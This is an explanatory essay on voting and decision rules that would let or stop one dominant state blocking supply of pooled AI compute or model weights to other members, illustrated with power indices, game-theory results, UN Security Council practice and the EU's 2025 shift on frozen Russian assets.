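# Decision rules that stop one member from blocking supply in multilateral AI arrangements

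## Who decides whether shared AI is supplied

When several states pool AI computing power, or leave a trained AI model with a common body, they need a rule for when a member receives its share. Some rules require every member's consent, some require a majority, and some require no vote at all. The choice of rule determines whether one powerful member can block supply to the others. In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two leading models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order eighteen days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and foreign governments had no vote on either decision.

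Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, conclude that Europe's strongest cyber capability comes from a private company under a licence that a foreign government can revoke. They propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that builds its own models and guarantees its members access to them. This would move the decision from Washington to a council of members, but if the council's rule lets its largest member refuse, the smaller ones will still depend on a single government for access.

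### What states would hold in common

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data; in inference, the trained model answers questions or carries out tasks. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) note in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of inference grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training stays the same however many people use the model. States can therefore sensibly split the cost of training.

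Model weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine how a model processes information and generates output, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without asking its developer. They can also adjust it with their own data, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE notes. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), a software connection that sends their questions to the model and returns its answers. Those customers lose access as soon as the developer closes the connection.

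Few states could do all this alone. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn, however, that the method behind these figures is shaky.

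In a shared data centre, members would buy chips jointly and get computing time in return. The chips do not all have to be in one place. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe distributed training, which lets sites in different countries work on the same training run, but nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models. The law of the state hosting each site governs its building, staff and power supply.

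The other arrangement is a deposit, in which a custodian, perhaps an international organisation, keeps the weights and hands over a copy or opens an API when the rule allows. Abecassis and colleagues leave it to the founding members whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or mix these methods. The choice matters for members' security because a pool can stop machine time or close an API at any hour, but cannot reliably take back a copy of the weights. Members that fear misuse of the weights can therefore refuse effectively only before delivery, and are likely to fight hardest then. Machine time given to one member is also lost to the others, whereas copying the weights does not reduce what the pool can supply, so a refusal to hand them over has to rest on risk or rivalry rather than shortage.

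### Four steps between a member and its share

A supply decision, meaning a decision to give a particular member its share of the pooled good, has four steps in practice: eligibility, approval, delivery and continued service. A member can fail to get its share at any of them.

Eligibility rules determine whether a state may receive anything at all, based on whether it has paid, signed and kept the safety rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would allow a state to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of AI. Many proposals include a condition of this kind because access is the incentive they offer. ICT4Peace (2026) holds that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats the sharing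 of AI resources as a way to bring in states that are not at the forefront. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a state could lose access to a common compute pool for serious or repeated violations. A body that could never refuse anyone would therefore lose much of its purpose. But whoever judges compliance can also keep a state out without any vote on its request.

Approval decides whether a particular member gets a particular model, or a particular number of hours of machine time, at a given moment. Voting rules govern this step, and an eligible state can still be refused.

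After the body approves supply, someone still has to start the machines or send the file, and they may answer to a government that voted no. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls belong to states rather than to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and that a body governing compute would similarly depend on what states do outside its mandate. A member could therefore win its vote and still never receive the necessary export licence.

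Continued service matters more for AI than for most goods because models become outdated quickly. Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. A member with last year's weights still has something close to the best if the premium is small, but if it is large, withholding the new model is almost the same as withholding supply. Whether each new model needs fresh approval therefore matters a great deal, because such a requirement gives a state that failed to block the original delivery another chance with every release.

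### Four families of rule

A hypothetical pool with ten members and 100 votes makes the rules easier to compare. The dominant state, which contributes most of the chips, holds 37 votes, and the other nine members hold seven each. One of the nine asks for its share, and all ten members, including the applicant, may vote on the request.

Under unanimity, supply needs the consent of every member. Each member therefore has a veto, meaning it can stop a decision that all the others want. Vote weights make no difference, because a member with seven votes can block supply as effectively as the dominant state can. States accept such a rule when they care more about never arming a rival than about being sure of their own share. Many councils use a milder version, consensus, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects. This lets a state stay silent if it dislikes a decision but doesn't want to be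 seen blocking it.

Majority rules set a threshold, the share of votes a decision needs to pass. A qualified majority sets it above one half. Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes, usually according to what they pay in or how much they use. With a two-thirds threshold, supply in the example needs 67 votes. The nine smaller members have 63 between them, so they cannot supply one of their own unless the dominant state agrees. They could under a simple majority, which needs 51 votes. The dominant state's veto depends on both its weight and the threshold, because it has a veto only when all the other votes together are too few to pass a decision. Smaller members can also stop a decision if enough of them combine to form a blocking minority. Five of the nine, with 35 votes, would be enough here.

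Release criteria replace case-by-case votes on supply. Members agree in advance on conditions, such as paid contributions, a clean inspection and a data centre that meets a security standard, and any member that meets them is entitled to supply. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this type of rule to countries outside its proposed joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would count as in good standing and receive cheap, restricted API access. Such rules are weakest where someone has to decide whether a state has met the conditions, because a loosely worded condition, such as "poses no security concern", lets a member block supply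 again.

With a reversed vote, supply goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. If the threshold stays at 67 votes, the dominant state needs five allies to block supply. The rule protects every member, which is both its appeal and its main drawback. The nine smaller members have only 63 votes together, so they cannot cut off the dominant state, and a member that has begun to misuse the model keeps its supply until its opponents gather 67 votes.

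### The default, and who has to gather votes

A reversed vote differs from an ordinary one in its default, which is the outcome if the body decides nothing. The default is no supply under unanimity and ordinary majority rules, but supply under a reversed vote. Release criteria also make supply the default once a member has met the conditions.

The default matters when members are absent. Suppose the dominant state, the applicant and three others favour supply, and the remaining five members stay at home. The supporters have 65 votes out of 100. If the threshold is two-thirds of all votes, the applicant gets nothing, although nobody has objected. Under a reversed vote, the same absences would have given it its share. Counting the threshold only on votes cast weakens this effect, so the rules on abstentions matter too. Whoever has to gather the votes also faces other problems. Allies want favours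 in return, meetings are delayed, and a state in urgent need bargains badly. A sound default puts that work on the side that can wait more easily, though members will disagree about which side that is when the good is dangerous.

One argument for pooling also depends on the default. Abecassis and colleagues expect the differing interests of member states to make blanket withholding harder to sustain than it would be for a single state. This is right if withholding requires a decision, but if supply requires one, the same differences make supply harder. For a service already running, the default can be to continue until someone stops it or to lapse each year unless the members renew it.

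### Blocking and compelling

A member with the power to block, or stop a decision, often lacks the power to compel, or carry one through. In the invented pool at a two-thirds threshold, the dominant state can block every request but needs five more members to approve one. Its diplomats could truthfully say that it does not control the body, even though it can turn down any applicant.

In Forethought's design, who can compel a decision and who can block one varies from one part of the institution to another. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to compel ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. Major decisions, including the release of model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so the United States could block them but not compel them. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds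 of the founders would have to agree to unlock the model. With the nine founders that the design suggests, six could unlock it even over American objections, and four could keep it locked. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres, which Forethought intends as a guard against an American takeover of the machines. But if each founder can use its switch alone, any founder could interrupt everyone else's compute, and none could compel its return.

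When supply requires a vote, a blocking minority can deny a member the share it applied for. Under a reversed vote, supply continues unless members vote to cut it, so a blocking minority protects the applicant's share.

### What older pools can teach

No multinational project has yet built frontier AI, so evidence on how these rules work has to come from bodies that pool something else their members fear losing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to members that run short of foreign currency, using money its members have paid in, and a refusal hurts most in a crisis. Votes are weighted largely by those payments, so the IMF is a good case for studying a dominant state's veto. The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because borrowers repay the IMF, which can then lend the same money again and can withhold later instalments, whereas members need not return a copy of model weights.

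The IAEA is a closer parallel to AI in that it deals with a dangerous good. It inspects nuclear facilities and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for members whose normal supply fails. However, fuel stays usable for years, while a model becomes outdated much sooner. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, but one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, so a state that is refused chips has fewer other suppliers to turn to.

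Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that pooled communications capacity by building and owning a global satellite network. ITSO (2025), which has carried on Intelsat's public role since a 2001 restructuring moved the business into a private company, traces its founding principle to a United Nations resolution that satellite communication should be open to all nations without discrimination. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* prefers this precedent to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, arguing that AGI would serve mainly commercial uses. The argument is reasonable, and Intelsat did have a dominant member, the United States. But a dominant state has a stronger reason to refuse to share a leading AI model, because the model can help its holder build the next one, while a telephone circuit gave its user little help in building a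 rival satellite system.

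## When one member's votes are enough to block

Suppose the members' shares of the votes add up to 1, and a proposal passes when its supporters hold at least a threshold q. If a member with share w votes no and everyone else votes yes, the supporters hold 1 − w. The member therefore has a veto exactly when 1 − w < q, which is the same as w > 1 − q.

Likewise, a group can block when its members' shares add up to more than 1 − q. A decision rule prevents every group of k members from blocking if and only if the k largest shares add up to no more than 1 − q, because no other group of that size has more votes.

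### Six members, four thresholds

Suppose six states, A to F, hold 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5% of the votes in a pool. The table shows who can stop a decision at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Votes needed to block | Members with a veto | Help A needs to block | Fewest members that can block without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | more than 49% | none | any one member except F | four (B, C and two others) |
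| 60% | more than 40% | none | any one member | three (B, C and either D or E) |
| 67% | more than 33% | A | none | two (B and C) |
| 85% | more than 15% | A and B | none | one (B) |

Small members may like a high threshold because fewer of them have to combine to block a decision. But a small member that wants its own share has reason to prefer a lower threshold. No state can block that share alone at 51% or 60%, but A can at 67%, and either A or B can at 85%.

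At a 60% threshold, A has no veto because the other five members hold exactly 60% of the votes, but a small change would give it one. If the treaty required "more than 60%" instead of "at least 60%", the other five would fall short. If F left the pool, A's share of the remaining votes would rise to about 42%. If D could not vote on its own request, and the pool counted only the other members' votes, A would have 44%. Founders who want to deny the largest member a veto therefore need to leave a margin, or cap its votes again whenever the membership changes.

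No threshold above one half can stop A and B from blocking together. They hold 60% of the votes, so the other members could pass a decision without them only if the threshold were 40% or less. At a threshold that low, two opposed groups could each pass their own decision. If the members want blocking to take at least three states, they have to change the weights or require a minimum number of blocking states as well as a share of the votes.

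### Power is not vote share

Members without a veto still differ in how often their votes change the outcome. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman measured a member's power to prevent action separately from its power to initiate it. Both measures start from a list of every way the members could split between yes and no, which for six members is 2⁶, or 64, combinations. A member has a "swing" in a passing combination if the proposal would fail without its vote.

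*The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech, 2002) defines a member's power to prevent action as its number of swings divided by the number of combinations that pass. The power to initiate action is the same number of swings divided by the number of combinations that fail, since each swing also corresponds to a failing combination that would pass if the member joined it. The Banzhaf index divides the swings by the number of ways the other members can vote, here 32, which gives the chance that the member's vote decides the outcome if all the others vote at random. Researchers often rescale the index so that the members' figures add up to 100% and each figure is that member's share of all the swings.

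At a threshold of 51%, A needs partners with at least 11% of the votes to pass a decision. Of the 32 possible sets of partners, only four are too small (nobody, D alone, E alone and F alone), so 28 combinations pass with A. Two more pass without A, because B, C, D and E together have 55% and can win with or without F, which brings the total to 30. A has 26 swings, because its vote is not needed in the two of its 28 combinations that include all of B, C, D and E. Its power to prevent is 26/30, or 0.87, and its power to initiate is 26/34, or 0.76.

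At a 67% threshold, A needs partners with at least 27% of the votes, and 18 of the 32 possible sets of partners have enough. Nothing passes without A, so it has a swing in all 18. Its power to prevent is therefore 18/18, or 1, the value for a member with a veto. Its power to initiate falls to 18/46, or 0.39.

| Threshold | Passing combinations out of 64 | A's power to prevent | A's power to initiate | A's share of all swings |
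|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 30 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 54% |
| 60% | 26 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 67% | 18 | 1 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 85% | 7 | 1 | 0.12 | 27% |

A has 40% of the votes but 54% of the swings at the lowest threshold. B has a third more votes than C, yet each has 12.5% of the swings at that threshold, because C's votes would complete a majority wherever B's would. The gap between votes and power also appears in real bodies. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculated that in 1999 the United States had 17.55% of the IMF's votes but 25.4% of the power over decisions that needed a simple majority.

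Raising the threshold makes it easier for A to block decisions but harder for A to get them passed. A dominant state in an AI pool might gladly accept that trade-off, because it has its own chips and models and so loses less than the others when the body cannot act. If the default is no supply, a deadlock means that the body supplies nobody.

These figures describe the rules, and Coleman did not offer them to predict behaviour. They treat every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. If B always followed A, the two would have 60% of the votes and could pass anything at a threshold of 51%, leaving the other four with no power.

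### Counting the blockers

In the Council of the European Union, national ministers vote on EU laws. A proposal normally passes if at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27) support it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a blocking minority must also include at least four states. If only three vote against, the other 24 win even if they have less than 65% of the population. The four-state minimum is meant to prevent a very small number of the most populous states from stopping a decision, according to the Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers*.

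Kurz and Napel (2015) write the rule as a formula in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*. A proposal passes if it meets both the 55% and the 65% tests, or if all but three states support it. The second condition is a separate way to pass, which Intelsat also had. In 2014, when the EU had 28 members, Germany, France and the United Kingdom had about 42% of the population. The other 25 states therefore failed the 65% test, but the second condition would have let them pass a law against all three.

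The protection is weaker than it looks, because the large states needed only one partner, and even Malta, with less than 0.1% of the population, would have been enough. A minimum number of blockers forces a dominant state to find allies, but a state that can offer aid, weapons or market access can often recruit a small one easily. The rule does at least make another member share responsibility for the refusal.

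In the six-member pool, with its 67% threshold, requiring at least two members to block would end A's veto, since any five members could approve supply over its objection. A and F could still refuse together. The EU's minimum of four would be far too high for a body this small. Any three members could then approve supply, so D, E and F, with 25% of the votes, could approve supply to themselves against the other 75%. In general, if a body has n members and blocking takes at least m of them, any n − m + 1 members can pass a decision whatever their weight, and a dominant state will look at that number before it joins.

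The EU also has a version that adjusts to the size of the group. Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) covers votes in which some states do not take part. A blocking minority must then include one more state than the smallest number that could together have more than 35% of the participating population. In the six-member pool, the same method would require two blockers at 67%, where A has enough votes to block alone, and three at 60%, where A needs a partner.

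If a proposal comes from anyone other than the European Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the same article requires the support of 72% of the states, representing 65% of the population, but sets no minimum number of states needed to block it. If a pool copied this arrangement, a member's protection against a veto would depend on who put its request to the vote.

### Dividing machine time when nobody has a veto

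Removing vetoes has a drawback, and its size depends on what the members are voting about. Leech reports Coleman's view that most collective decisions are about actions with fixed consequences for each member, and that only a few divide a prize. A yes-or-no vote on giving one member a copy of a model is about an action in this sense, while a vote on sharing a year's machine time divides a prize.

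Suppose members divide a fixed quantity by vote, each cares only about its own share, and any group with enough votes can impose a new division. A division is stable if no such group could make all its members better off by replacing it. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core. Bachrach, Meir and colleagues (2012) note in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* that the core may be empty. It is empty under majority rule.

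The proof for three equal members is short enough that Crosetto, in *G&S TA 7*, sets it as a classroom exercise. Let the shares be x₁, x₂ and x₃, adding up to 1. Any two members can outvote the third and take everything, so a stable division has to give each pair at least 1 already:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide, so no stable division exists.

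*Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) states the general result that the core, the set of stable divisions, is non-empty if and only if some member has a veto. If member i has no veto, the others can win together without it, so a stable division must give them the whole quantity and leave nothing for i. If nobody has a veto, this applies to every member, so everyone would get nothing, which is impossible when there is something to divide. If a member does have a veto, giving it everything is stable, because no group can win without it and it has nothing to gain from a different division.

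So the six-member pool has no stable division at 51% or 60%, because a group with enough votes can always replace the current division with one that all its members prefer. Suppose the pool has 100 hours to allocate at the 51% threshold and starts by dividing them in proportion to votes. A and C can vote themselves 60 and 40. B, C, D and E can then replace that with 25, 45, 15 and 15, which all four prefer. A can then win over D and E by offering them 25 each and keeping 50 for itself.

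With a veto, the result is stable but hardly fair. At a 67% threshold, the only stable division gives all the hours to A, and at 85%, any split between A and B is stable. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a similar example in which four parties divide $100 million. When the threshold is 80%, every winning group needs the same two parties, who can keep all the money.

In practice, members who got nothing would leave and take their chips with them if they could. The theorem applies in full only where the winners can take everything from the losers. If members have a right to withdraw their own contributions, they would still fight, but only over the extra value that pooling creates. That right is worth less to a state that paid for chips on another member's territory.

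In votes on model weights, members choose among a few options instead of dividing a fixed quantity, so the relevant figure is the Nakamura number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura. It is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. If there are fewer options than this, there is always at least one that no winning group would replace with another, provided no member's own preferences are circular. With as many options or more, there are some patterns of preference in which every option loses to another, so the vote can cycle. If one member has a veto, every winning group includes that member, so the Nakamura number is infinite and this cannot happen.

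At 51%, the six-member pool has a Nakamura number of three. No member belongs to all three of the winning groups A and B, A and C, and B to E. A yes-or-no vote therefore always produces an answer, but a choice between releasing the weights, opening an API and refusing may not. Suppose A and F prefer the API to the weights and the weights to refusal. C wants the weights, and prefers refusal to an API that leaves users dependent. B, D and E prefer refusal, then the API, then the weights. The API beats the weights with 85% of the votes, the weights beat refusal with 60%, and refusal beats the API with 55%. Each option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

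A higher threshold helps here. If a proposal needs m of n equal votes, each winning group leaves out at most n − m members, so it takes at least n/(n − m) groups, rounded up, for every member to be left out of at least one. Ten equal members who need seven votes have a Nakamura number of four, which is enough for three options. The members can also put each request as a single yes-or-no question, which works at any majority threshold.

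Machine time can be divided in far too many ways for either remedy to work. Members who want to avoid vetoes should therefore set their shares by a formula, for example in proportion to what each pays, and recalculate them every year without a vote. They still have to agree on the formula at the start, but at that point each state can refuse to join, so everyone has a veto and any division they all accept is stable.

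### What holds majorities together in practice

Legislatures may be a counterexample to this conclusion. They divide budgets by majority vote every year, and most of them do not keep overturning the last division. Their members meet repeatedly, make side agreements and follow rules about who may propose what. If those practices are enough to keep a division stable, a compute pool could manage without a formula.

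Repeated dealings can hold an unstable arrangement together. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) uses the example of three people who decide each month which two will share a room. Bella gets a payoff of 2 from living with Ann, 3 from living with Carol and 1 from living alone. In a single month, she and Carol would both gain by leaving Ann out. But if everyone expects that Ann and Carol would then pair up from the next month on, Bella would get 3 once and 1 every month after. She stays with Ann if (1 − δ)3 + δ ≤ 2, which holds when δ, the weight she puts on the future, is at least one half. The same reasoning could keep a majority from taking a neighbour's hours.

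Whether the threat of later exclusion deters a member of an AI pool depends on how patient that member is. A state that believes this year's models will decide its position for decades has a low δ, so the threat will not deter it. States that expect a long, gradual contest are easier to deter.

Side agreements can help or hurt, depending on who can see them. Ali and Liu show that when everyone can observe payments between members, the group can still punish a deal because it can treat the payer and the recipient differently. It cannot do this when payments are secret. In their model of negotiations where some players have a veto, promises and punishments can produce fairly equal divisions, but these divisions break down once members can pay each other in secret. Governments can hide favours in arms sales, loans or intelligence sharing, so a pool cannot count on seeing them.

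Other models start from the fact that the current division is often the default in the next round of bargaining. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) describes two of them, by Bowen and Zahran (2012) and Richter (2014), in which players keep their demands moderate because of punishments that waste part of what there is to share. In a compute pool, that would mean something like leaving chips idle to punish a greedy majority. The punishers would lose machine time too, and everyone would gain by calling the punishment off, so it is hard to see why the majority would believe the threat.

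Agenda rules are probably the most common reason real majorities are stable. If one member or official controls which proposals come to a vote, most of the possible counter-offers never appear. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) studies a chair who makes successive proposals for dividing a dollar. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by departing from), the chair ends up with the whole dollar whenever there are at least three rounds. In another, the chair never gets all of it, provided every voter starts with a positive share. The same agenda rule can therefore produce very different results, and a small member cannot know in advance which it will get. If the dominant state held the chair, it could still decide who received machine time even after losing its veto.

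As the objection says, majorities can avoid endless revision even when no member has a veto. But they do so through patience, openness about side payments or a powerful chair, and members of an AI pool may lack the first two and have good reason to fear the third. A formula can be stable without any of these, as long as a simple majority cannot rewrite it. The pool can set a high threshold for amendments, which would give the dominant state a veto over changes to the formula. That veto is much less dangerous than one over supply, because every member keeps its current share when an amendment fails.

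## Unanimity and the case for keeping a veto

A dominant state may ask for a veto over supply itself, as well as over changes to a formula. The oldest way to grant this is to require unanimity.

### Silent and absent members

Strict unanimity requires every member to vote yes, so an abstention or absence blocks a decision. Many treaties soften the rule so that a government can abstain without blocking the decision or endorsing it. Under consensus, the World Trade Organization's usual method, the chair asks whether anyone objects instead of holding a vote.

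| Rule | A member objects | A member attends but stays silent | A member stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unanimity | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Unanimity with abstention allowed | blocked | passes | depends on the treaty |
| Consensus | blocked | passes | passes, if enough others attend |

In the Council of the European Union, a minister who abstains does not prevent a unanimous decision. The effect of an absence is open to dispute if the treaty does not mention it. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) on anything more than procedure. But between 1946 and 1954 the Security Council adopted 64 such decisions while at least one of the five abstained, according to the United Nations' *Article 27*, a record of theRacouncil's early voting practice. The Soviet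 Union stayed away from January to August 1950, in protest at who held China's seat, and the Security Council passed its resolutions on the Korean War without it. Moscow called the resolutions illegal, and the other members replied that an absence was no different from an abstention.

Under strict unanimity, a delegate who is still waiting for instructions from home blocks another member's share of an AI pool just as a delegate who refuses would.

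### Why technical bodies gave it up

Early international organisations required unanimity because governments believed that imposing a decision on a state against its will violated its sovereignty. The League of Nations kept the rule for most questions. But the unions that ran technical services across borders had begun to decide by majority in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Unanimity was impractical for them, and their narrow mandates made losing a vote tolerable. Governments also tended to send technical experts to the unions' meetings, and these experts accepted a lost vote more easily than diplomats did.

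Unanimity is still common. About 35% of intergovernmental organisations in the period after the Second World War used it, compared with 45% that used majority voting and 20% that used weighted votes. Small organisations and those dealing with security are the most likely to choose it. An AI pool could be seen as either a technical or a security organisation, because renting out machine time looks like a technical service, while handing over the weights of a model that can find software flaws looks more like an arms transfer.

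### The participation argument

The best case for a veto today is that no state can be bound without its consent, and a state supplying most of the good will stay out if the others can outvote it. Without that state, the pool would have almost nothing in it, so smaller members would do better with a veto, even if the dominant state turned them down half the time.

The premise about consent is true, but a state can consent once, by signing a treaty that lets the others outvote it later, as members of the technical unions did. The premise about an empty pool is strong for compute, because Abecassis and colleagues estimate that all states other than the US could together pool at most a third as much as the US has. The partnership of mid-sized economies that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose depends on a smaller pool still being worth having.

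That leaves the claim that the dominant state would stay out. Suppose membership is worth B a year to it, compared with not joining, and it expects to lose n important votes a year, each at a cost of L. It gains by joining if

B > nL.

A veto reduces n to zero, but the condition can hold without one. A right to leave at short notice limits L, and so does a rule that decisions do not bind members who were outvoted. Powerful states accepted majority voting in the UN General Assembly after ensuring that most of its resolutions would be non-binding. Western powers accepted one vote each in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the World Trade Organization's predecessor, because it was mainly a forum for negotiation and they could withdraw easily. The participation argument is therefore strongest for a body whose decisions bind its members and are hard to escape.

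### What the great powers got in 1945

The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and the great powers refused to set it up without a veto. The four governments sponsoring the San Francisco conference (the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China) defended the veto in a June 1945 statement, printed in the Official News Service's *Voting Procedure*. They argued that nobody could expect a permanent member to act on a decision it had not agreed to in a matter as serious as international peace.

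In return for the veto, all five permanent members of the Security Council joined the United Nations, and all five are still members. The veto may have been necessary in 1945, but a veto had not been enough for the League of Nations a generation earlier. The United States never joined the League, even though the unanimity rule would have protected American interests there, and Germany, Japan and Italy all left.

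It is also hard to establish whether the veto was necessary, because the evidence is largely the great powers' own word. One permanent member later told the Council that the Charter might never have come into force without the June statement. That member may have been right, but any state bargaining for a veto has reason to exaggerate its readiness to stay out. The other governments could not test the threat without risking the whole organisation, and they signed the Charter.

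The veto's drawback appeared quickly in UN Security Council votes on new members, which resemble supply decisions because each concerns a single applicant. Up to 1954, whenever an applicant had the seven votes it needed out of eleven but a permanent member voted no, the application failed.

### How one veto becomes two

The veto does not cover procedural matters, which in the early Council needed any seven votes. But under the four sponsors' statement, a permanent member could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. It could therefore block a proposal by first vetoing the motion to treat it as procedural and then vetoing the proposal itself.

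The Soviet Union did this in May 1948, when the Council considered appointing a sub-committee to hear evidence on the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia. Eight members voted to treat the matter as procedural and two voted against, one of them the Soviet Union. The French president of the Council ruled that the motion had failed. Four elected members challenged the ruling, but it stood because only six members voted to overturn it, one short of the seven needed. Nine of the eleven members then voted for the sub-committee, but a second Soviet veto blocked it.

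The same manoeuvre failed in September 1950. China's seat still belonged to the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which tried to stop the Council from inviting a representative of the People's Republic. Nine members voted to treat the invitation as procedural, and China voted no. This time the Council's British president ruled that the motion had passed. When he put China's challenge to the vote, nobody voted either way, and the ruling stood.

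The Council's rules explain much of the difference. A president's ruling on a point of order stands unless the Council overrules it, so a challenge is a vote on overturning the ruling rather than upholding it. This default protected the veto in 1948 but defeated it in 1950. The Council voted on such a preliminary question five times between 1946 and 1950, and the procedural side won only in 1950.

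Disputes over classification also weakened a rule meant to restrain the great powers. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. In February 1946 Syria and Lebanon brought a complaint against France and the United Kingdom, which denied that a dispute existed. Some members pointed out that if a permanent member could veto the finding that a dispute existed, it could escape the duty to abstain. The Council avoided deciding the point, and France and the United Kingdom abstained voluntarily.

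If an AI pool gave its dominant state a veto over "major" decisions only, or barred members from voting on a rival's request, who received supply would depend on how "major" and "rival" were interpreted. It would help to list in the charter the decisions that the veto covers. The UN General Assembly tried a list in 1949, naming 35 categories of decision that the Security Council should treat as procedural, and so exempt from the veto. But the Assembly could only recommend the list, and not all the permanent members accepted it.

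### How the EU escaped a renewal veto

Members of a body with a unanimity rule can sometimes get around it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze the Russian central bank's assets under its ordinary sanctions regime. *EU triggers emergency clause to indefinitely immobilise Russian assets* (Liboreiro, 2025) reports that the frozen assets totalled €210 billion, including €185 billion at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels. Every six months, all 27 governments had to agree to renew the sanctions. If one refused, the sanctions would lapse and the Russian central bank could take its money back.

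No government ever let that happen, but each could use the deadline to win concessions. In March 2025 Hungary vetoed the renewal of sanctions on individuals three times in a week, and the other members removed several names from the list to win its agreement, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). Ukrinform's *EU backs indefinite freeze of Russian assets* notes that Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister at the time, had repeatedly threatened to block renewals and then backed down. By late 2025 European governments also feared that Washington would try to take control of the assets as part of a peace deal with Moscow.

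On 12 December 2025 the Council changed the legal basis to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. The Council argued that money returned to Russia would prolong the war and damage Europe's economy, and it banned all transfers to Russia's central bank. LaPresse (2025) reported that 25 states voted in favour and two against in a written vote. Fortune (2025) reported that Hungary and Slovakia had objected.

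The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) has no expiry date. The ban is to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid reparations to Ukraine and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy. Even then, the Council has to amend the regulation on a proposal from the European Commission. The Commission must complete its first review of the ban by the end of 2026. Kreilinger (2025) points out in *Article 122 TFEU* that the amendment needs a qualified majority. Hungary or Slovakia could once have ended the freeze alone by withholding its consent. Now the two together would need the Commission's proposal and the votes of at least 13 other states.

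A court may strike down this way around unanimity. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by a group of legal scholars, argues that the measure is really foreign policy, which the treaties reserve for unanimous decision. Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). One of the bank's arguments is that the Council needed unanimity, according to *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. In October 2026, with the case still pending, the court allowed 12 member states and the Commission to join on the Council's side.

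In September 2026, the court dismissed a Hungarian case over the use of profits from the frozen assets to arm Ukraine. It held that it had no jurisdiction over a decision so closely tied to foreign policy (Ancsy, 2026, *Elutasította a befagyasztott orosz vagyon felhasználását célzó uniós kezdeményezést támadó magyar keresetet*). The ruling does not settle the matter, because the Council may find it harder to rely on that reasoning for a regulation based on an economic article.

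Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the vote should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Kreilinger warns that the states that lost this veto may use their remaining ones more often.

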